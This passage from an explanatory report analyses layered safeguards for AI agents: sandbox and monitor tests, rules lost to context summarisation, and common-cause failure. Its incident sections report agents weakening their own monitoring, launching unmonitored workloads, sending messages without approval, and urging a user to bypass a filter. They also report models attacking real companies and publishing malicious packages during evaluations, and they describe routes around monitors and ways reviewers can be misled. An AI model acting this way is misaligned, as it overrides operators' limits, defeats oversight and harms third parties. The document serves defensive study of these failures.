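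A second experiment tested whether the agents could fetch a page from an internal server. Claude Code and Gemini CLI have built-in tools for fetching web pages, and these check the destination. In the scripted runs, however, all three agents could reach the server through the shell. With the real model in charge, Codex CLI reached it in all five runs and Gemini CLI in one of five. Claude Code's model did not try in any of its five runs, so its safeguards can't be credited with the result, since the scripted runs had shown that its shell could reach the server. Codex CLI has no built-in fetching tool, so its model had to use the shell. The researchers suspect that this and other differences in tools and instructions explain the different results, but they did not test them separately.

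They report only that no exception occurred in five runs, not that the result always holds. When an event occurs in all five runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval they use for its true frequency extends down to 57 per cent. An agent that did something only 57 per cent of the time would still do it five times in a row in about 6 per cent of such experiments. Scripted runs do not have this problem, because the same script gives the same result each time, but they show only what the software permits. All the results apply to particular product versions running without a person at the keyboard.

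The researchers conclude from these experiments that access checks sit in individual tools and not in the process. This is too broad for file access. Outside bypass mode, Codex CLI confined its processes with a sandbox in the operating system's kernel, Claude Code asked for approval, and both safeguards held. The file experiment is therefore strongest as evidence about bypass mode, where users have chosen to accept more risk. Even there, a user who saw Gemini CLI's file tool block access outside the working folder could reasonably have believed that the folder was a boundary.

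Several other experiments found limits that applied to the wrong thing. Claude Code reported that it had stopped a background task when it had only removed the task from its own list, and the process kept running. In all 45 runs, sub-agents, which an agent starts to do part of its work, could write outside the working folder if and only if their parent could, so delegating a risky job to a sub-agent adds no protection.

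### What the guarantees leave out

Researchers have proposed systems that would check every action in one place. They are fairly open in their papers about where the protection stops, but readers can easily miss this beside the main results.

Aegis checks agents' tool calls and works with 14 frameworks for building agents. It intercepts each call before it runs, searches its text for 22 patterns that suggest an attack or a leak, and applies any rules the operator has written. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) report in *AEGIS* that it blocked all 48 attacks in a collection they had assembled from known techniques, but they acknowledge that it may miss new ones.

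The paper is subtitled *No Tool Call Left Unchecked*, but its threat model excludes calls that bypass Aegis, such as a direct API request from outside the program that Aegis has modified. A script started by an agent can make such requests. Aegis would examine the call that starts the script and might recognise something dangerous in the text, but it would not intercept the script's own requests. Better patterns would not remove this limit, because it comes from Aegis's position in the harness.

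David and colleagues offer a mathematical proof instead of a test. Their system is for agents that look for security flaws in a client's computers. These agents must be able to act against some targets but not others. The operator writes a contract that specifies the permitted targets, the allowed and forbidden kinds of action, limits on resources, and where the agent may send its findings. A monitor checks each proposed action against the contract and a record of the agent's past actions. In one of their examples, the contract permits 10,000 web requests, so the monitor would refuse the 10,001st.

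Let P be any finite sequence of actions that the agent proposes, C the contract, and Run_C(P) the sequence of actions that the monitor allows. The central theorem is that Run_C(P) satisfies C for every P. The proof proceeds one action at a time. The record of allowed actions starts empty, and an empty record breaks no rule. When the agent proposes an action, the monitor allows it only if the longer record would still satisfy the contract. Otherwise, the monitor refuses the action and the record does not change, so no step can introduce a violation. The proof requires no assumptions about the model, so the theorem holds even if the model is mistaken, manipulated or hostile. A computer has also checked the proof.

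The proof assumes that the monitor receives a correct description of every real effect of the kinds the contract covers before that effect occurs. David and colleagues call this the Effect Observability Assumption, and they state that the theorem does not apply if a tool bypasses the monitor. The proof also excludes information hidden inside permitted messages or in the timing of actions, and mistakes in the contract. They say their approach moves trust from the model to a small piece of software that people can inspect. This is a real gain, but the operator still has to establish that nothing can bypass that software, and a proof about the monitor cannot help with that. They advise confining any newly acquired tool in a sandbox that forces its actions through the monitor.

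### Keeping the check out of the agent's reach

An agent with permission to edit code and settings may be able to edit the safeguards too. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, OpenAI disclosed on 20 October 2026 that two of its agents, while doing routine coding work, had weakened monitoring meant to detect misbehaviour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that nothing stopped either run automatically and that OpenAI has no satisfying explanation for the behaviour.

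OpenAI requires a check called Auto-Review for all internal use of its coding agent. The company had already expected Auto-Review to block attempts to get round security measures, and has since given it specific instructions to detect and block attempts to disable monitoring. The new instructions may help, but Auto-Review still has to recognise such an attempt among ordinary code changes.

OpenAI also plans to require a documented safety case for the monitoring of every category of workload, and to automatically shut down any workload that falls short. This would address a gap the company identified in the same disclosure. In several other cases, a monitored agent had launched a new workload with monitoring turned off. The automatic shutdown depends only on whether a running workload has proper monitoring, so it doesn't need to recognise what the agent did or why, and it would also catch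 a person's mistake. The shutdown mechanism also has to be out of the agents' reach, or they could bypass it as they bypassed monitoring.

A check is also only as trustworthy as the information it uses. Li and colleagues found that Codex CLI's reviewer, a language model that approves or refuses actions, receives the agent's own justification along with the action, and that the software stores the reviewer's verdict in a file the agent can write to. They did not try to mislead the reviewer, so they don't know how often that would work. In another experiment, agents ignored a false date in a written note in all 30 runs because they looked at the computer's clock. But when a tool returned a false time, they accepted it in all 15 runs. A shop that forbids changes during a sale should therefore have the database server enforce the dates by its own clock, not by a date the agent supplies.

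### When everything depends on one checkpoint

When every action must pass the same checkpoint, a mistake in its rules applies to all of them. If the checkpoint breaks down, either everything gets through or all work stops. It can also slow the whole system, since each action has to wait to be checked.

Part of this objection rests on a misunderstanding of complete mediation, which requires a check on every access but not the same check on all of them. The shop's database server and its storage company can each run their own. A single route can also have two checks. David and colleagues place a more flexible check near the model, in front of the strict monitor to which their proof applies. The flexible check can take an action's purpose into account and refer doubtful cases to a person. The strict monitor may still refuse an action that the flexible check wrongly allows, and the flexible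 check may catch an action that would take a route around the monitor.

A checkpoint that breaks down and lets everything through is usually no worse than having no checkpoint, unless it has powers of its own. A gateway that holds the passwords for every service, for example, creates a new danger, because anyone who takes control of it gains access to all those services. Designers can reduce this danger by letting the checkpoint refuse requests but not make them, though a gateway that decrypts traffic cannot avoid handling secrets.

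A checkpoint that blocks every action when it breaks down is safer but more disruptive. Li and colleagues simulated five kinds of failure, such as a garbled reply or no reply at all, in the reviewing models of Claude Code and Codex CLI. Both tools blocked the action in every case, after one to three minutes of retries. Blocking is right for a request to delete records, because a deletion can nearly always wait. It is less clearly right for an agent halfway through restoring a crashed website, so the operator has to decide in advance which actions, if any, should proceed without the check.

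The time a check adds depends heavily on the kind of check. In a test on a local machine, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each tool call, or less than a second over a task with 100 calls. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so nobody would notice the delay. False alarms are a bigger burden. Yuan and colleagues found that Aegis wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2 per cent. If each call in a 100-call task carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 70 per cent. All six were ordinary database queries that resembled an attack, so an agent that works mainly with databases would probably trigger more false alarms, at least until somebody adjusted the rules.

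Reviewing models need much more computation than simple rules. Li and colleagues measured about 6,000 tokens of input (a token is a word or part of a word) for each action that Codex CLI's reviewer examined, and between 30,000 and 180,000 for Claude Code's. Human review is slower still. It makes sense to apply simple, fast rules to every action and use models or people to review only the few that the rules cannot settle.

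The speed of a check affects safety, because people switch off checks that get in their way. All three coding agents in *Ring-0 by Default* have a bypass mode, and that was the mode in which all three let the shell write outside the working folder. A check that users regularly turn off is not always invoked, even if no agent could get around it.

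## Safeguards inside the model: training and written instructions

A model's training applies wherever the model runs, including on machines without a sandbox or monitor. No setting can remove it, even one that puts a coding agent into bypass mode. Written instructions are nearly as portable, because the harness can add them to any task. People who build and secure agents disagree about how far either counts as a safeguard on the failure path.

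### At the start of every route

Every route begins with a request from the model, so the first arrows leading out of the agent form a cut, as the last arrows in the drawing do. If the shop's model never requests anything that would delete customer records, the agent won't delete them through the database tool, a script or a stray password, even if nobody foresaw that route. One disposition can cover every resource, whereas the shop has to set up checks at the last arrows one by one.

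Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, takes a similar view in a September 2026 assessment of security incidents. The company expects secure infrastructure to remain one of several necessary layers and wants Claude to behave appropriately when other layers fail.

The model's disposition easily meets three of the four conditions for stopping a failure. Nearly every harmful action depends on a choice by the model, and the model can prevent the action by not requesting it, before anything has happened. The exception is an effect the model never chose, as when a faulty script deletes more files than the model intended. The fourth condition is that the safeguard must be working at that moment, and the main argument against relying on the model is that its disposition may not meet this condition.

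### Inside the part that fails

Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, argues that nothing operating at the level of language can make an agent safe. He says training and instructions improve a model's judgements but do not constrain its actions. He compares them to asking computer users to follow a security policy that the operating system does not enforce. Such a policy works against accidental misuse but not against a determined attacker or a systematic failure.

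He has three more specific objections to written instructions. A model processes its rules and any malicious text through the same mechanism, so it cannot reliably tell them apart. Long conversations can gradually shift what the model treats as permitted. When one model's output becomes another's input, a successful manipulation can spread from agent to agent.

Fokou's alternative, Parallax, splits the agent into two processes. One contains the model and can only propose actions. The other carries out an action only after a validator that the model cannot alter has approved it. The validator settles most cases with fixed rules and uses a classifier or a language model for those that need more judgement. The design treats the model as fully untrusted, whatever its training.

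Fokou tested the design by sending tool calls from 280 attack cases directly to the validator, bypassing the model. The validator blocked 98.9 per cent of them in its default configuration and all of them in its strictest one. Fokou built both the system and the test, so the figures need independent confirmation. The method also assumes that the model has already failed, so it cannot show how often training would have prevented the harmful call. Fokou's statement that written rules give "zero protection" once an attacker controls the model follows from the same assumption.

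In a narrower version of the objection, drawn from process safety, a model's training may count as a protection layer against one cause of failure but not against another. The same was true of the alarms at Buncefield, which depended on the gauge. If an administrator has accidentally given the shop's agent too much access, the model may notice and hold back, so its training could count as a layer. It cannot count if the model mistakes the production database for a test copy, because the same mistake makes the deletion look harmless.

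Training can also introduce the fault. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. It had misbehaved less before this training. The tasks came from Anthropic's real training environments, and when the company reviewed its current environments in spring 2026, it found problems in more than 10 per cent of them.

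A trained disposition also fails Anderson's test of verifiability, because developers can only sample the model's behaviour and hope that the sample is representative.

### When a rule drops out of the context

An agent on a long job accumulates more text than its model can take in. The harness then replaces the older text with a summary, a step called compaction. The summary may keep the goal and the progress but omit a rule such as "wait for approval". *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when a summary leaves out such a rule.

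The researchers gave five models ordinary office and technical tasks in a simulated environment, such as sorting a mailbox or restoring a failed service. The operator's rules never changed, and there was always a permitted way to finish. They varied the urgency of the task, whether the model's context still contained the rules, and whether the environment made a forbidden action possible. They recorded a loss of control only if an unauthorised action changed the simulated environment, so attempts that the system blocked did not count.

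The first experiment covered six kinds of task and 1,200 runs. With both levels of urgency combined, each rate below comes from 300 runs.

| | No forbidden action possible | Forbidden action possible |
|---|---|---|
| Rules kept in the context | 0% | 9.33% |
| Rules left out | 0% | 55% |

The two zeros follow from the design, since an agent cannot take a forbidden action that the environment does not offer. They are not evidence about the models, but they illustrate why removing a route is so effective. It works whether or not the model remembers the rule. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) accordingly separates a model's disposition to act from the boundary yield, the chance that an attempt takes effect.

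The other two figures do depend on the models. Agents crossed the boundary in 28 of 300 runs when they had the rules and in 165 of 300 when they did not. Urgency mattered less. When the rules were missing and a forbidden action was available, urgency raised the rate from 49.3 to 60.7 per cent, although the rate fell slightly for one of the five models.

Ying and colleagues then tested agents on ten new kinds of task, all urgent, with the rules missing and a forbidden action available. Agents lost control in 62 per cent of 250 runs. When the researchers repeated the tasks with the original rules in place, the rate fell to zero. In one task, the agent was supposed to prepare to restore an earlier version of a production system, then wait for the release owner's approval. It restored the old version in all 25 runs without that rule and in none of the runs with it.

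A final comparison tested whether compaction itself is harmful. On four of the tasks, agents lost control in none of 100 runs with the full text, none of 100 with a summary that kept the rules, and 87 of 100 with a summary that omitted them. The researchers reused the runs that omitted the rules from the previous experiment and chose the four tasks with the highest rates, so the 87 per cent does not separately confirm the 62 per cent.

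These results are strong evidence that written instructions can prevent violations. Ying and colleagues changed only the text available to the model, and every violation in the ten new tasks disappeared. The same comparison shows that the protection can be lost completely when the text is removed. However, they removed the rules deliberately, so their figures do not show how often summaries drop rules in practice. In the first experiment, agents also broke rules they still had in about one run in eleven, so the absence of violations in the new tasks does not fully generalise.

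The runs without rules also give a rough idea of what training achieves alone. In the ten new tasks, 38 per cent of these runs ended safely, but the share ranged from 8 to 70 per cent across models. Some of the safe runs may owe more to luck than to caution, since an agent could have happened to take the permitted path. It would be unfair to call the agents in the unsafe runs disobedient, because their context no longer contained the rule they broke.

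Ying and colleagues recommend a simple fix in which the harness stores permissions, prohibitions and stopping conditions separately from the task history and never summarises them. Conventional software can then guarantee that the model receives these rules, but not that the model will follow them.

### The Irregular evaluations

In 2026, models from at least two developers broke into real companies' systems during tests involving Irregular, a contractor that evaluates models' hacking ability. Anthropic gave the first account in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026). Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt described a simulation without internet access, but the network was open because of a misunderstanding between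 Anthropic and Irregular.

The models had their usual safety training, but Anthropic had switched off the filters its released products use to block cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. The prompt set no limits on where to look for the hidden information. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment. When that failed, little besides the model's own judgement protected outside companies.

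| Model | What its written reasoning made of the target | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Recognised in each run that the company was real | No |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Considered that the internet might be real, then concluded that it was simulated | No; the session timed out |
| An internal research model | Took the systems for simulated ones until late in the run, then recognised a real company | Yes |

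Opus 4.7 gained access to several hundred rows of a company's production data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it. In July, Anthropic considered these cases closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, the models' disposition to act as intended. It was somewhat encouraged that the newest model, the internal one, had stopped.

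Anthropic withdrew much of this in September. In August, it had found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. The company also concluded that it had too readily accepted the models' statements about what they believed. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and partly to recklessness.

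Much of the new evidence comes from replays, in which researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the original record. When they replayed the internal model's decision to stop, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time, so the original stop may have been luck. During its run, Mythos 5 correctly labelled only about 1 per cent of the evidence as a sign of the real internet. Separate copies of the model, shown the same tool outputs one at a time, judged that 79 per cent came from real systems.

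Clearer evidence that the target was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did. At the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package, signs of a real network led it to acknowledge that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it still took actions outside the sandbox in about 45 per cent. Only an explicit statement that it was connected to a live machine on the public internet stopped it from publishing by the original route.

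The position of an instruction also mattered. Researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40 per cent when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Without a reminder, it never stopped. These replays began in the middle of an attack, so the figures may not apply to a fresh task. But they show that a rule can become much less effective while it is still in the context, and protecting it from summarisation would not prevent this.

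The original prompts had a simpler defect, which was that they described the environment instead of giving an instruction. A statement that there is no internet access becomes false when somebody leaves the network open. An instruction not to use the internet would still have applied. Anthropic now asks outside testers to phrase boundaries as instructions and to state what is in scope.

Meta disclosed a similar case in early August. In a statement quoted by The News, the company said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cites unnamed sources who identify the model as Muse Spark 1.1. Irregular told Reuters that it was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's, according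 to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026). OpenAI's July incident had a different cause. Its models exploited an unknown software flaw to leave an isolated environment, then attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

An accurate description of the network might not have been enough for every model. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Kumari adds in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that it continued even when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. In replays from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began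 the attack 83 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

Replacing a model therefore changes a safeguard on every route at once. The new model may be safer. In Anthropic's simulated version of the package incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30 per cent. But Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed how badly Mythos 5 could behave, so an operator cannot safely assume that developers will notice when a new model is worse.

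### Stopping when a task meets a rule

In the conference talk *AI's Jurassic Park Period*, Aaron Stanley (2026), head of information security at the data software company dbt Labs, regards outside checks such as sandboxes, traffic filters and logs as essential but not sufficient. He argues that an agent under pressure to finish can understand a constraint, decide that the task matters more, and proceed with whatever capabilities it still has.

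He gives two examples from his own work. In one, he asked an agent to draft a message to a customer and show it to him first. A standing instruction also required the agent to ask before using its message-sending tool, but it used another tool to go ahead without his approval. In the other, a filter stopped an agent from reaching a website, and the agent suggested the user install a browser extension to get round the filter. A separate control blocked the installation.

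Neither example quite supports his conclusion. In the first, only instructions constrained the agent. A hold on all outgoing messages, whichever tool sent them, could have stopped it. In the second, the extension case, an outside check did stop the agent. That case is still troubling because the agent tried to use a person to remove the obstacle. If the user had been free to install the extension, the protection would have depended on whether they realised what it was for.

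Stanley wants agents to treat such a conflict as a reason to halt and explain the problem. Any exception to a rule would have to come from outside the agent. A second agent would check the proposed action against the rule's purpose, and a person would receive an explanation of the conflict instead of a yes-or-no question about an obscure command. Stanley expects this to cost more and to leave some risk, and he reports no test of the design.

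Anthropic's replays of the internal research model provide some evidence for the first part of his proposal. The researchers added an instruction that let the model end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason to believe that the environment had failed. The model then gave up in every replay within four turns of discovering that its assigned target had gone offline. At a later point, when it was already considering whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40 per cent of replays. An instruction to halt may therefore work best before the model starts looking for alternatives.

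### Permitted actions that still do harm

Stanley's best argument comes from a mistake he made about twenty years ago. He went to collect data from a client's computers for a federal investigation but had forgotten the USB key that licensed his software. He used a backup method, which altered the timestamps on the files. The investigators might have needed those timestamps to establish who knew what and when. His job was to copy the data, so checking whether he had permission to access it would not have helped.

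The shop's agent could do the same kind of harm. Suppose it is allowed to email customers about their orders, and an employee asks it to send a delivery update containing the customer's new address. Earlier in the conversation, the customer mentioned that she had left a violent partner who can still read her email. The tool, the recipient and the credential are all permitted, and a fixed rule that blocked this message would also block many harmless ones.

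The acting model is well placed to prevent this harm because it already has the conversation. A reviewing model or a person might also catch it if the harness passes on the relevant part of the conversation and someone has decided that delivery updates need review. Any of them would have to understand why an ordinary email is dangerous here. Parallax's fixed rules could not provide that understanding, and a language model used as a validator would rely on the same kind of judgement that Fokou does not trust in the agent.

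Other harms are easy to describe in advance and are never part of the agent's work, such as deleting every customer record or sending data to an unknown address. The shop needs a check outside the model to prevent these, because the model may misread the situation, lose the rule or follow an attacker's instructions. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the network in the Irregular evaluations had been closed, as intended. The outside companies' protection would then not have depended on a model recognising that they were real.

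## Layers that fail together

A shop that chooses a cautious model for its agent and limits the agent's database account has two safeguards on every route to the database server. Both are in the right place, and the account limit adds a great deal of protection if it holds when the model goes wrong. But if whatever misleads the model also tends to remove the limit, the two safeguards protect the records little better than one.

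### Multiplying the chances of failure

Layer of protection analysis starts from an initiating event, which would lead to an accident if nothing stopped it. Analysts estimate how often the event happens. They then multiply that frequency by each layer's probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the layer does not work when the plant needs it:

accident frequency = f × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

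Here f is the frequency of the initiating event and each p belongs to one layer. According to the UK's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), analysts compare the result with a target frequency. Primatech describes the estimates as orders of magnitude.

Suppose the shop's agent mistakenly tries to delete customer records through the database tool ten times a year. The approval rule lets one attempt in ten through, and one time in ten the database account has deletion rights it should not have. The shop then loses its records 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. An agent that tries again after each refusal would make more than ten attempts a year.

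In the formula, a safeguard that is not on the failure path does not lower the overall probability of failure. If the agent uses a script that the approval rule does not cover, the rule's probability of failure is 1, so multiplying by it has no effect.

For safeguards on the path, the formula assumes that the layers fail independently, meaning each is equally likely to fail whether or not the others have. This may not be true of the shop. Reviewers may miss most deletions during a sale, when they are busy and somebody has also widened the account's rights to get urgent work done. If the account permits deletion in half the cases the reviewers miss, both safeguards fail with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The shop then loses its records every two years, although each safeguard alone may be as reliable as before.

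The error from assuming that layers fail independently grows with the number of layers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together one time in ten, so nine of the techniques add no protection.

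### Shared causes and the beta factor

Most real safeguards fall between these extremes. Some of their failures are independent, and others are common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several safeguards. In his lecture slides *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand divides the shared cause into a root cause, which explains why an item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why others failed with it. If Buncefield had had a second high-level switch, also missing its padlock, the missing padlocks would have been the root cause and the shared contractor the coupling factor. Rausand advises looking for similarities between safeguards, such as the same design, software, maintenance staff, procedures or location.

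Engineers usually quantify shared failures with the beta-factor model. It divides an item's failure rate, λ, into an independent part and a shared part, λc. The ratio β = λc/λ is the fraction of the item's failures that also affect the other items. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat call the beta-factor model the de facto model because it is included in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems.

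If two safeguards each fail one time in ten and a tenth of those failures are shared, the probability of a shared failure is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Each safeguard also fails independently with probability 0.09. The chance that both fail is therefore about 0.01 + 0.09² = 0.0181, compared with 0.01 under the product rule. For n safeguards that each fail with probability p and share a fraction β of their failures, the chance that all fail is approximately βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

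| Number of safeguards | All failures independent | One failure in ten shared | One failure in twenty shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0181 | 0.0140 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0107 | 0.0059 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 0.0051 |

If a tenth of failures have a common cause, no number of safeguards takes the chance of total failure below 0.01. Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA conference paper, puts the typical share of common-cause failures at about a tenth and concludes that adding identical units beyond two or three usually helps little. The table also shows that, with three safeguards in place, halving the share of common-cause failures helps more than adding a fourth safeguard. Halving the share reduces the chance of total failure from 0.0107 to 0.0059, while a fourth safeguard reduces it to 0.0101.

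Rausand points out that the model assumes a shared cause disables every item, so it cannot represent one that disables two out of three. The model also holds the total failure rate constant, so lowering the rate of shared failures raises the rate of independent ones. In practice, someone must choose β by expert judgement, from data or with a checklist. The checklist in IEC 61508 has about 40 questions and gives values between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors, and lower values for the logic units that process their signals.

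Those ranges describe hardware, and there is no good reason to expect AI safeguards to fall within them. The model also requires identical safeguards, and the shop's are not identical. But the floor applies regardless of these details, because the layers all fail together at least as often as the cause that disables them all occurs.

### A flood and a line of software

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan off from the electricity grid. Emergency diesel generators started and powered the cooling systems, as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the site. According to the IAEA's report on the accident, only one emergency generator, an air-cooled one at Unit 6, continued to supply electricity. Two others of the same type survived, but the water flooded the switchgear that should have distributed their output. The water also disabled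 the batteries at Units 1 and 2, and fuel melted in three of the plant's reactors.

Several generators were on the failure path, and in an ordinary power cut they would have backed one another up well. A flood was different because the same water could reach so much of the equipment. The plant had both diesel engines and batteries, but this variety did not help much when both were in flooded rooms. The share of common failures in a set of safeguards therefore depends on the initiating event.

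The European rocket Ariane 5 failed on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, because a software fault shut down both a critical unit and its backup. The two identical units measured the rocket's position and motion, with one active and the other ready to take over. The inquiry board found that both ran the same software, which the developers had reused from Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, and a number derived from that speed became too large for the space the program had reserved for it. The backup unit shut down, and the active unit shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second later. The flight computer then treated diagnostic data from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence.

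The board traced this to a habit of preparing only for random hardware faults. Shutting down a faulty unit makes sense if the other one works, but both units had the same software error from the start. Moving the backup to a different part of the rocket would not have helped. Different software might have, but the board also found that the units' requirements did not include Ariane 5's trajectory. A second team working from the same requirements could also have failed to account for it.

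An earlier NASA paper, Jones's *Common Cause Failures and Ultra Reliability*, names the two patterns. Fukushima was a common event failure, in which a single external event disables several systems. Ariane 5 was a common mode failure, in which systems fail in the same way for the same reason, possibly at different times. The distinction affects the remedy, because a spare generator in a distant warehouse survives the flood, but a spare navigation unit running the same program still fails on the next flight.

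### Four layers around a language model

In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) apply the product rule to an insurance company's assistant that answers staff questions from claims files. They group its safeguards into four layers. The first is the model's training and written instructions. The second is a set of filters that check its inputs and outputs. The third is access control, which decides which documents each employee may retrieve. The fourth is an architecture with two separate models, where one reads untrusted documents but has no permissions, and the other has permissions but receives only a summary of those documents.

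They assign each safeguard a probability of stopping each kind of request, then multiply the chances of missing it. A prompt injection is text that tries to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if a user types it and indirect if it sits in a document that the model reads. With each safeguard added to those before it, the calculation gives these shares of attempts that succeed:

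| Safeguards in place | Direct injection | Indirect injection | Unauthorised retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model only | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Input filter added | 12% | 76% | 100% |
| Output filter added | 6% | 42% | 100% |
| Access control added | 6% | 42% | 2% |
| Separate models added | 6% | 4.2% | 2% |

Darapaneni and colleagues chose these probabilities as illustrations. Their simulation of 2,000 requests of each kind came within 1.5 percentage points of the formula, but it used the same probabilities, so it checks only the arithmetic. The table is useful for showing which safeguards have no effect on a given failure. Only one of the five safeguards protects against unauthorised retrieval. Three of the others, the model and both filters, do nothing about it because they can't tell which files an employee may read.

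More filters also have a price. On the same assumed figures, the input and output filters together block 4.9 per cent of legitimate requests.

Darapaneni and colleagues then list three ways the multiplication fails. Two filters trained mainly on English may both miss a request in Telugu written in Latin letters. An attack may get through the channel between the two models, which reduces the separated architecture to a single layer. And if a model judges the output of another model from the same family, an input that fools one is likely to fool the other.

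### A monitor that shares the agent's model

The same-family problem matters for agents because developers increasingly use language models to review tool calls, and the agent's own model is a convenient choice. It can interpret the task as well as the agent can, and the operator already has access to it. But it also has the same training, so if that training causes the model to misinterpret what a command does, a second copy will probably approve the command for the same reason the first proposed it.

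Darapaneni and colleagues state flatly that the judge fails when the model it judges fails, but they do not measure how often. The two need not always fail together. In Anthropic's investigation of the Mythos 5 incident, separate copies of the model recognised far more signs of the real internet than the model had during its own run. The copies had the same training as the model, so the difference must have come from what else was in the context. The copies were judging evidence, not deciding whether to block an action, but the result suggests that a fresh copy can notice signs that the acting model's own reasoning has led it to dismiss.

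How likely a monitor is to fail along with the agent depends on its inputs as well as its model. Codex CLI's reviewer receives the agent's justification for an action. If biased reasoning produced the action, the justification carries that bias into the review. Leaving it out would reduce this effect, but the reviewer would then refuse more harmless actions whose purpose is not obvious. Malicious text on a web page is harder to deal with, because a monitor may need to read the page to understand the action, which exposes it to the same text.

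Using a different model removes some common causes of failure, but the replacement may be less capable. The operator should compare the two candidates on the agent's own mistakes. Suppose a monitor built on the agent's model misses 5 per cent of harmful actions in a general test, but 50 per cent of the harmful actions that the agent proposes by mistake. A monitor built on another company's model misses 20 per cent of both. The other company's model is the better second layer, even though it does worse in the general test.

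Dung and Mai also consider a more speculative danger, collusion, in which AI systems cooperate to defeat the oversight one is supposed to exercise over another. Measuring whether the systems make independent mistakes would then miss the problem, because the monitor would approve an action it had recognised as harmful.

### Do alignment techniques share their failures?

Dung and Mai mainly study techniques that act on the model itself. They took seven alignment techniques and seven failure modes, or conditions under which a technique might fail, and judged each of the 49 combinations by reasoning from the published literature, without running experiments.

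Three of the techniques fit easily into how companies train models today. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs and training favours the ones they prefer. AI feedback replaces some or all of the human raters with a model that applies written principles. Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model.

The other four are less conventional as training methods. In debate, two models argue before a human judge. Representation engineering finds the internal activity associated with a concept such as honesty and alters it. Iterated amplification has a person break a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger one on the results. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict but pursue no goals of its own.

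| Condition | Techniques it may defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The technique costs more than developers will pay | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to feign good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
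| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Later training on a narrow task spoils behaviour in general | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Judging an answer is no easier than producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI | None |

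The three conventional techniques share five of the seven failure modes. Dung and Mai attribute this to the techniques' shared training process, and conclude that relying on them alone carries high risk. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since only the last condition in the table clearly defeats both. Dung and Mai therefore want more research on combining them, although they know of no demonstration of debate in a highly capable general model. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest crosses in the table but would be expensive, and companies in a race may not pay for them.

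Some entries in the table are less certain than they appear. Dung and Mai write that iterated amplification may be prone to both deception and collusion, but their table lists it as prone to neither. For Scientist AI, they count extreme abilities as a failure mode in the text but leave the question open in the table. They call the analysis exploratory and acknowledge that other techniques and failure modes would have produced different results.

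Even a perfect version of this table would not yield a beta factor, because it records that two techniques can fail under the same condition, but not how likely the condition is or how often both would fail if it arose. For example, two training methods might both be vulnerable to feigned good behaviour and still catch different instances of it.

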